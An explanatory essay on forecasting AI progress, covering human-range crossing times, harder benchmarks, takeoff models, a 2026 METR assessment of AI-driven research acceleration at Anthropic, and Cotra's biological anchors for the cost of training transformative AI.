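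New methods also arrive at irregular times. In 2010 and 2011, every ImageNet team mislabeled at least a quarter of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. AlexNet, a neural network, then cut the error rate to about 16% in a single year. Alexander recalls that as late as September 2015, no Go program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. The stretch of the 30-year crossing from below professional level to champion level therefore took only months.

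A single score can also hide an uneven mix of abilities. Alexander suggests that self-driving cars in 2017 had far better reflexes than people but coped much worse with ice or animals on the road, which put them between bad and good drivers overall. A score can overstate ability when the test leaves out cases that machines handle badly. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still outperformed object-recognition models in real-world uses, even though the models did well on existing datasets, because researchers had no measure of how difficult each image was.

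If the human range were narrow, AI would take a long time to reach it and then cross it quickly. Progress on ImageNet fits this pattern, but progress in the games does not. Games may be a poor test, though, because novices play so badly that almost any program that follows the rules can match them. A mouse cannot play chess at all, so the chess scale cannot show the large step from mouse to human. Weak players may also be using very little of what their brains can do. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer used by a child who is only allowed to play Minecraft, and so has to build a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks.

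Language models provide a broader test than chess. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long they would take to go from seeming dull to seeming brilliant, though he puts the time at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years at most. That is much longer than a day but much shorter than AI took to cross the human range in chess.

### Harder and harder benchmarks

Since 2019, test designers have repeatedly released a harder benchmark once models began to master the previous one. In the first two ARC-AGI tests, the test-taker must work out the rule behind a few colored grids, and the third consists of small games without instructions. Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains original mathematics problems in four tiers, the last at research level.

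| Benchmark | Launch | Early best score | Score near the top | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 87.5%, December 2024 | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | about 85%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 99.9% with one harness, September 2026 | 6 months |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | under 2% | probably by September 2026 | 22 months or less |
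| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

The Tier 4 scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The date for Tiers 1–3 is based on the assumption that a model able to solve nearly all of Tier 4 can also solve the easier problems.

The last column makes the trend look more dramatic than it is. A score near zero doesn't show how far a model is from success. Language models in 2020 were very far from solving ARC-AGI-1, while those of March 2026 may have been only one improvement away from solving ARC-AGI-3. If one burst of progress lets models solve several benchmarks at about the same time, the newest will have the shortest time from launch to solution, however hard it is. This may have happened with FrontierMath.

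The time between finishing one benchmark and finishing the next is a better measure of spacing. For ARC-AGI, models took 14 months to get from about 85% on the first test to about 85% on the second, and another seven months to finish the third. But the last interval depends on the harness, the software through which a model takes the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. With the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models, it scored 62.7%, so by that measure it had not finished the test.

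Other conditions changed as well:

- **Attention:** Few teams worked on ARC-AGI-1 in its early years, and a million-dollar contest began only in 2024.
- **Spending:** OpenAI's o3 used thousands of dollars of computation per task to score 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98% at 52 cents per task.
- **The questions:** Epoch AI's 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50, so the early and late scores are not on quite the same test.

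"Harder" also means different things in the two series. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, so the test targets a weakness of machines, not a higher level of human skill. FrontierMath's upper tiers are harder for people too, which makes them more relevant to the spacing of human-defined levels. Neither series suggests that AI needs longer to master each harder benchmark, but two series with so many changes between tests cannot establish that the intervals will keep shrinking.

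### From crossing times to research taste

Forecasters have no long series of measurements for research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The AI Futures Project therefore estimated how fast AI will improve at it from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human skill on various other measures.

The AI Futures Model expresses research taste in standard deviations, a measure of how far someone is from the average of a group. By default, the top researcher in a thousand is 3.1 standard deviations above the median and gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. If effective compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year and AI takes *T* years to get from the median to that researcher's level, then

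standard deviations gained per tenfold increase in effective compute = 3.1 / (*g* × *T*)

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, so *g* is 1. A three-year crossing, as with ImageNet, implies about one standard deviation per tenfold increase, which would make the AI's experiments about 1.5 times as valuable. A 30-year crossing, as with Go, implies a tenth of a standard deviation and a gain of only 4 or 5%. (These are illustrations. An actual estimate would use the growth of effective compute during each crossing, which is hard to reconstruct for a draughts program from 1956.)

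Ryan Greenblatt guesses in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of skill within a profession, with "huge error bars". At that rate, AI would need 2.6 orders of magnitude more effective compute to get from the level of the median researcher to that of the top one in a thousand. This is close to the ImageNet case and far from the Go one.

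Research taste will probably improve more slowly than performance on games and tests has. Games and tests give immediate scores, and a program can play millions of games, whereas a research decision may take months to prove right or wrong. A sample of completed crossings also makes the typical crossing look shorter, because it leaves out the tasks on which AI is still stuck. For example, AI Impacts cites one roboticist's estimate that, over 20 years, robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level.

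Other differences suggest that AI could cross the range of human skill faster in AI research than it did in the older games. Small teams worked on those games with slow computers, while AI companies now spend billions of dollars and have a strong interest in automating research. The researchers at an AI company are also all trained professionals, so the gap between the median researcher and the best is smaller than the gap between a beginner and a champion. In chess, professional level is a rating of around 2200. At the average rate of progress, a program would have needed about 16 years to get from there to the top, compared with 49 years from beginner level. But even a range limited to experts can take a long time to cross, as the medical case shows.

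More recent crossings deserve more weight because their methods and budgets are closer to today's, but they don't remove the doubt about slow feedback. The weighting has a large effect on forecasts. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the rate at which AI speeds up research takes about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to its new estimate of how quickly taste improves.

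### Effort per step and time per step

The claim that higher levels take longer can mean that each step needs more effort or more calendar time. Effort includes computation, researchers' work and money. As with effective compute, a step that needs much more effort than the one before can take no longer if the available effort grows quickly enough.

Chess programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best human player. Between 1957 and 2006, the best programs gained about 43 Elo points a year. Between 2006 and 2020, when they were already better than any human, they rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. A 400-point gain thus took about nine years in both periods. The comparison is approximate because the early ratings are uncertain and the later ones come from a rating list for computers.

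Later steps used far more computation than earlier ones, because computer hardware became at least a hundred times as powerful each decade. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports tests with Stockfish, a leading chess program, and attributes 30–50% of the recent gains to computation and the rest to better algorithms. If hardware had stopped improving and algorithms had kept improving at the same pace, each step would have taken 1.4 to 2 times as long.

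ImageNet results provide some evidence that progress is slower at higher levels of skill. Accuracy kept rising after 2015, but more slowly than before. This may be partly because an error rate below 5% leaves little room for improvement on the test, even if the underlying ability is still growing.

For the ARC-AGI tests, the interval fell from 14 months to seven, if the result from the more favorable harness is accepted. If effective compute grew tenfold a year throughout, it would have grown about 15-fold in the first interval and about fourfold in the second, so the effort per step would also have fallen. But if developers increased their effort faster in 2026 than in 2025, the second step may have needed as large a multiple as the first. The dates alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

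The record therefore gives little support to a general rule that higher skill levels take more calendar time to reach. It is consistent with higher levels taking more effort, at least in chess, where developers kept up a steady pace only because their computers improved exponentially.

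## When AI speeds up AI research

AI developers can get help from the AI systems they have already built, in addition to the faster computers from chip makers that chess programmers depended on. When a system does some of the research needed to build the next one, reaching one capability level can shorten the wait for the level above it.

Suppose two levels would be five years apart if people did all the research. If AI at the lower level doubles the pace of progress and the pace then stays constant, the wait is two and a half years. If the speed-up climbs steadily from twofold at the lower level to tenfold at the higher one, the wait is about 15 months.

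How far the speed-up can climb depends on how quickly research gets harder. In Kwa's model for METR, the growth rate of software efficiency S rises with research labor (to the power α) and falls as S increases (to the power β). Now suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Labor then grows in proportion to S, and

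time for the next doubling of S = 2^(β − α) × time for the last doubling

If α is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without new chips. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last unless computing power keeps growing. Kwa puts α at around 0.2, so a software-only singularity would require β to be below that, which is a demanding condition. The formula may be too pessimistic, though, because it counts only the number of AI researchers and ignores improvements in their quality.

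The computing power available for experiments also limits the speedup. If there is enough for ten experiments, a thousand AI researchers can still run only ten, although they may choose better ones.

A gap between two levels can shrink a great deal even if β is larger than α. In the five-year example, the higher level arrives before it matters whether the tenfold speed-up would have lasted. Self-sustaining acceleration matters more for distant levels, such as artificial superintelligence, than for the next level up.

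### Davidson's takeoff model

The researcher Tom Davidson built this feedback into a quantitative model in 2023. It starts from an estimate of the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task, and then asks how much less would be enough for an AI that can do 20% of them. The difference between the two is the effective-compute gap. According to the AI Futures Project, the model then splits AI software and hardware research into many tasks and repeats the same cycle:

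1. The effective compute available at a given time determines the share of research tasks that AI can do.
2. That share, together with the computing power for running AI and for experiments, determines the total research effort.
3. Research effort raises software efficiency, with each gain harder to get than the last.
4. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new level of effective compute.

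Davidson's central guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude of effective compute, and his median estimate of the time needed to cross it was about three years. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, crossing the gap would take four years. Crossing it in three would require average growth of about 22-fold a year.

Most of the help from automation comes late in the gap. When AI does 20% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 80%, which makes their labor go 1.25 times as far, whereas at 90% it goes ten times as far. A forecaster who sees little acceleration early in the gap therefore cannot conclude that progress through the rest of it will be just as slow.

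Newer data on compute and algorithms have moved the model's date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a model from Epoch AI with a similar structure, gives 2034. The width of the gap, which most affects the spacing between levels, is still a guess in both models.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the single gap with a series of milestones. In its model, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. The same equations apply throughout, but a different part of the process limits progress at each stage.

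The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). Automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, but the benefit runs out once computing power, rather than programmers' time, limits the number of experiments.

The second stage runs from the AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. The SAR follows almost at once if the first AC already chooses experiments about as well as the company's best people, but takes longer if the AC chooses them like a beginner, because the AI's taste then has to catch up while only faster coding helps the research along.

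After that, human researchers are no longer needed, and the forecast depends on how quickly AI can improve AI. The first milestone in this stage is a superintelligent AI researcher (SAR), whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that person's lead over the median one. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) come later. The AI Futures Project warns that it translates research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for TED-AI and ASI are less well supported than its date for the SAR.

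The fastest runs usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which leads to an AI with still better taste. The doublings speed up if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. They slow down in the median run, by the 20% per doubling mentioned earlier, and speed up in 38% of runs. The results range from reaching ASI a few months after SAR to stalling until the company gets more computing power.

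In December 2025, the authors' medians for the time from AC to ASI were 1.5 and 2 years. Those medians include a good deal of personal judgment. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance that the gap would be under one year and a 43% chance that it would be under three, so its median was more than three years. Lifland raised the two probabilities to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and because a company with a huge supply of AI labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on when takeoff would begin.

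The December model also forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the version the AI Futures Project used for *AI 2027* in April 2025. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could replace the coders. Eleven months later, METR published evidence on this speedup.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free for the analysis.

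According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's access included test scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many areas, headcount, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The system card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is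 higher because METR included newer, unreleased models.

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Members of the team disagreed with one another, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

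All of this applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. METR is less sure what has happened on broader and vaguer work. This is a serious limitation when forecasting an SAR, because choosing a research direction is one of the least well-specified tasks in AI research.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, and that other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are still a small part of the speedup but may soon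 matter more.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis in the following weeks.

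Anthropic's earlier statements were close to METR's estimate. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

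The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and interprets METR's report as showing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold has been crossed. Although this capability target includes an exact number, nobody can say with confidence whether or when Anthropic met it, even after eleven weeks with the company's internal data.

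### From the speed-up to a date for the SAR

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts five days after METR's report. They put the part of the speed-up that comes from AI at 1.7. The arithmetic is roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

They had not expected this in their August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. By this measure, Anthropic is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

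A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. If progress rises with labor to the power α, then

labor multiplier needed = (speed-up in progress)^(1/α)

A 1.7-fold speed-up takes 14 times as much research labor with Kwa's α of 0.2, but about three times as much with an α of 0.5. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With an α of 0.2, that would speed up progress 1.6-fold, close to Lifland and colleagues' figure. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. If the real increase in productivity is nearer threefold, METR's finding implies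 that research labor matters more than Kwa assumed.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates for the SAR:

| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, held constant | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | The gains that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
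| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson | A software-only singularity, if there is one | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste method is the simplest. It estimates when the AI's taste will match that of the best human researcher, assuming that Anthropic keeps its recent pace and doesn't speed up. The two dates differ because only one allows for uncertainty in the parameters. Most of the other simple methods also ignore any further speed-up from automation.

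For the filtered model, Lifland and colleagues again ran the AI Futures Model many times with different parameters, but discarded every run in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. They then looked at when the SAR arrived in the remaining runs. The filter changes the forecast by selecting runs in which AI's research taste is already good, in the median case as good as that of a median researcher by September 2026. It also lets automation keep adding to the pace, so the remaining distance takes less time.

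February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table. The runs that pass the filter are outliers, since even under Kokotajlo's parameters fewer than one in 25 reached 1.7. A result that surprising may mean that the parameters or the equations were wrong, and filtering can correct only the parameters. Lifland and colleagues explored several explanations but reached no strong conclusion. What Anthropic's staff told METR is also somewhat hard to reconcile with AI that already has a median researcher's taste, because one might expect a company with such an AI to let it choose more of the research.

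The filter should also account for how the speed-up developed. When Lifland and colleagues added the condition that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later. In a typical run that reaches 1.7 in November, the speed-up grows faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, so the extra condition removes many of the most explosive runs.

The 1.7 figure is far from certain. If the overall speed-up is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI is making progress about 1.24 times as fast. If the overall speed-up is 3, the same share gives 2.6. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so a result at the low end of METR's range would not be surprising.

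The mid-2028 date has a different weakness, in that it relies on what staff say about themselves. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, users reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated the help they got from AI. Also in May, METR (2026) criticized a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The survey's framing could mislead in either direction, so self-reports are a poor basis for a date, even a cautious one.

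Lifland and colleagues based their overall forecasts on all of this and other evidence. They all now expect the SAR to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The forecasters hope this assumption proves false, since they call for a pause. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the SAR was the end of 2028, about a year after his median for the AC.

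The probabilities for TED-AI are not much lower than one would expect for the SAR itself, so the authors apparently think it quite likely that AI would go from matching the best AI researchers to matching the best experts in nearly everything within months. The case for such a fast transition is weaker than the case for an early SAR, because METR's evidence concerns research at one AI company, and the step to every other cognitive field still depends on the model's rough translation from research ability to general ability.

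Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A simple assumption gives a similar date. If two years' worth of progress took the past 12 months, the next two years' worth takes six, and the time keeps halving, then unlimited progress fits into the next 12 months. Real research would reach some limit long before that, and the dispute is about how soon.

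### Diminishing returns and scarce experiments

METR initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising. Research gets harder as it advances and progress has depended on growing compute, so METR reasoned that some other input would have to increase remarkably to compensate. AI labor now seems to have increased that much. Skeptics can accept this and still doubt that the pace will keep rising.

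The reason is that, under the formula for labor, each further rise in the pace of progress takes far more labor than the last. If α is 0.2, doubling the pace takes 32 times as much research labor, and tripling it takes 243 times as much. AI can supply such increases for a while, since a company can run many copies of a system. Meanwhile, the problems get harder, which slows progress.

More labor also helps less when experiments are scarce. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, a company would still have to wait for its training runs, and large ones can take weeks or months. It could then speed up only by choosing better experiments, using less compute for each one, or buying more chips. The best reply to this objection is that more efficient software reduces the compute many experiments need. That reply is weaker for methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, as the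 benefits of switching to transformers did.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also points out that algorithmic progress has always been accompanied by growing compute. A July METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discusses the paper and whether feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. METR's study of Anthropic cannot answer that question, because it found only that compute had not grown *faster* than before, and compute was still growing. Nobody has yet observed how a leading AI company progresses when its AI improves but its compute stays constant, as in a software-only singularity.

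Cunningham and colleagues think it possible that only narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI, will accelerate. In that case, the AC and SAR could arrive much earlier than forecasters had expected, while the date for full automation of labor changed little. The gap between the lower and higher levels would then grow, even though the feedback was working as described.

METR, however, looked for limits and saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. Mowshowitz gives this considerable weight. But METR changed its mind about the limits several times as it received more detailed information, says it is not confident in the result, and could not publish the analysis behind it. The 12-month period includes the date when Lifland and colleagues expect the SAR, but it is so short that METR's finding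 is little evidence about whether the acceleration could continue to ASI.

### Doubts about the index

If Ramez Naam is right that AI's performance on real research tasks is falling further behind its benchmark results, an index made of benchmarks will overstate how much AI is improving as a researcher. Research gets faster only when AI helps with real tasks, so AI would speed up AI research less than the index suggests. OpenAI's rising success rates on real tasks are evidence that AI is still improving at them, but the results are too recent and too few to show whether the gap with benchmarks is closing.

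METR lists similar concerns about its own result. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look faster. METR also lists reasons the estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

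The shape of the curve is also debatable. Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos, a new and larger type of model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests several ordinary explanations. The jump may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, so the company may also have increased training compute by an unusual amount that it cannot repeat. In that case, the model arrived early without a change in the pace of progress.

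A single jump can't easily explain the whole acceleration, because scores for the unreleased models in METR's data kept rising quickly afterward. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the previous growth rate, fit the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and seem to be other versions of the same systems, so the recent part of the curve may contain less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

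These doubts make a speed-up well below 1.9 plausible, but they do not imply that there is no speed-up. Even a speed-up of 1.63 would be a large change for a company to sustain.

### Whether AI caused it

One alternative explanation comes from a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of running comments that began in 2024). There, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models went through a very similar change in 2024. Their scores on the ordinary version of the index began to rise about twice as fast when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody attributed that acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to have caused it.

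Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024, but in late 2025 they also began rising about twice as fast. The industry's frontier is not moving at four times its old pace, though one might expect it to be if reasoning models explained the change at OpenAI and AI assistance explained a separate one at Anthropic. Each company's pace has doubled once, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling should not be the same speedup as OpenAI's, arriving later.

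This explanation fits METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers combined and its view that other causes played a large part in late 2025. It explains less well why METR, which had access to internal records that nostalgebraist has not seen, concluded that most of the *present* acceleration comes from AI. The explanation and METR's conclusion could both be true if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance took over as the first effect faded. But then one cause would have to replace the other without changing the curve much, and the evidence that might show this is among the material Anthropic removed.

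The dispute over causes matters a great deal for the filtered model, which is built on the assumption that AI caused a 1.7-fold speed-up and will cause more. If the cause was instead a one-time improvement in training, the model's February 2027 date has no basis. The research taste extrapolation, which gives a date in the second half of 2027, depends only on the recent pace continuing, whatever caused it. To reject that date, a skeptic has to argue that the pace will fall or that rising benchmark scores do not bring equal gains in research taste. The second argument seems stronger, because METR's measurement does not cover work that requires research taste.

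Future scores should eventually distinguish a permanently higher pace from one that keeps rising, but probably not soon. dprkay puts the new trend at 29 index points a year. At that constant rate, Anthropic would gain 14.5 points in six months. If its pace instead doubled over a year, it would gain about 17 in those six months. That difference of less than three points would be hard to distinguish from the effect of one unusually good or bad model. On the dates that Lifland and colleagues forecast, the SAR could arrive before the index shows whether the acceleration is self-reinforcing.

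## Estimating from the brain, and what the assumed network costs to train

The methods described so far start from what existing AI systems can do. Until a few years ago there was little to measure, so many forecasters started from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. They estimated how much computation the brain performs, or how much it took to produce a brain, and then predicted when computers would reach that amount.

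### Matching the brain's operations per second

The roboticist Hans Moravec published an early forecast of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). He extrapolated from the retina's computation to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, and expected what was then called strong AI at around the same time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critical history of such forecasts written as an imaginary dialogue, notes that supercomputers reached that speed in 2008.

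The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. His figure is 2,000 times Moravec's, but at the rate computers were improving, that is a difference of only about 11 years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power, and in 2011 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

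Moravec was almost exactly right about the hardware, yet nobody built strong AI in 2010. A computer fast enough to run a brain-sized program is no use without the program. In 1988, people wrote most AI programs by hand, so creating one took little computation. Developers now train large networks on enormous amounts of data, which takes far more computation than using the trained network once. A forecaster who expects this to continue has to estimate the computation needed to train a network as well as to run it.

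### The cost of training a brain-sized network

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the training cost in 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were still in flux and that she had concentrated on her forecasting model's structure. Her target was a version of transformative AI, a single trained model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution if many copies were running.

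For a brain-sized network, her calculation has three terms:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *D*

- *F* is the number of operations the network performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three or four words.
- *H* is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. It is roughly how much experience the network must process to reveal whether a small change to it has made it better or worse.
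- *D* is the number of such data points that training requires. It rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.

According to Yudkowsky's report of Cotra's figures, *F* is about 10¹⁶, and a brain-sized network has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and needs about 10¹³ data points to train. If each data point takes one subjective second, training takes 10²⁹ operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³.

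### Cotra's anchors

Cotra was unsure which comparison with biology was right, so she used six and gave each a weight. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 summary of her report, and all assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Assumption about the network and how it learns | Operations to train it (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | It learns about as efficiently as a person does between birth and age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
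| Neural network, short horizon | It is brain-sized, and a data point takes between one second and 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | It runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a data point takes years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | It is brain-sized, and a data point takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | It is brain-sized, and a data point takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
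| Evolution | Developers have to repeat all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The **lifetime anchor** treats childhood and early adulthood as a single training run. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁶ operations per second the run would take about 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI gives 10²⁷ as Cotra's starting figure and 10²⁸ as her final one, so even the starting figure apparently includes an allowance for machines learning less efficiently than children. Cotra still thought the anchor's estimate was too low, because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because if so little computation were enough, a project on the scale of AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, would already have had a substantial chance of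 producing transformative AI.

The three **neural network anchors** assume the same network size and differ only in how long it takes to get a useful training signal. At the logarithmic midpoints of their three ranges, a data point takes about half a minute, nine hours and a year, for which the formula gives about 3 × 10³⁰, 3 × 10³³ and 3 × 10³⁶ operations respectively. The medians in the table are higher, by factors of roughly 30, ten and three, probably because Cotra adjusted each estimate to reflect what current machine learning could do. The increase is largest for the short horizon, so the short and long medians are five orders of magnitude apart instead of six.

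The **genome anchor** is based on how evolution produced the brain. Evolution selected a genome of less than a billion bytes, which builds a brain that learns the rest instead of specifying every connection. A developer might likewise search for a compact set of parameters that learns well. Having few parameters means training needs few data points (about a billion, if each takes three years and the total is 10³³ FLOP), but each one takes a lot of computation because a genome can be evaluated only over much of a life. Cotra gave this anchor less weight because the networks of the time looked little like a genome.

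For the **evolution anchor**, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time, and that on average each did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm. Neurons have existed for more than half a billion years, so a total of 10⁴¹ operations implies a few thousand per second per animal. (Some accounts of the report give 10⁴⁵, which would require tens of millions per second.) This anchor makes the most pessimistic assumption about learning, that developers will find nothing better than blind search. They already have a better method, gradient descent, which is the standard way to train networks and calculates how to adjust each parameter instead of trying random changes.

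### From operations to the year 2050

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount of computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

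Together these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, or about 1.74-fold once spending reaches its limit. The weighted average across the anchors was an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

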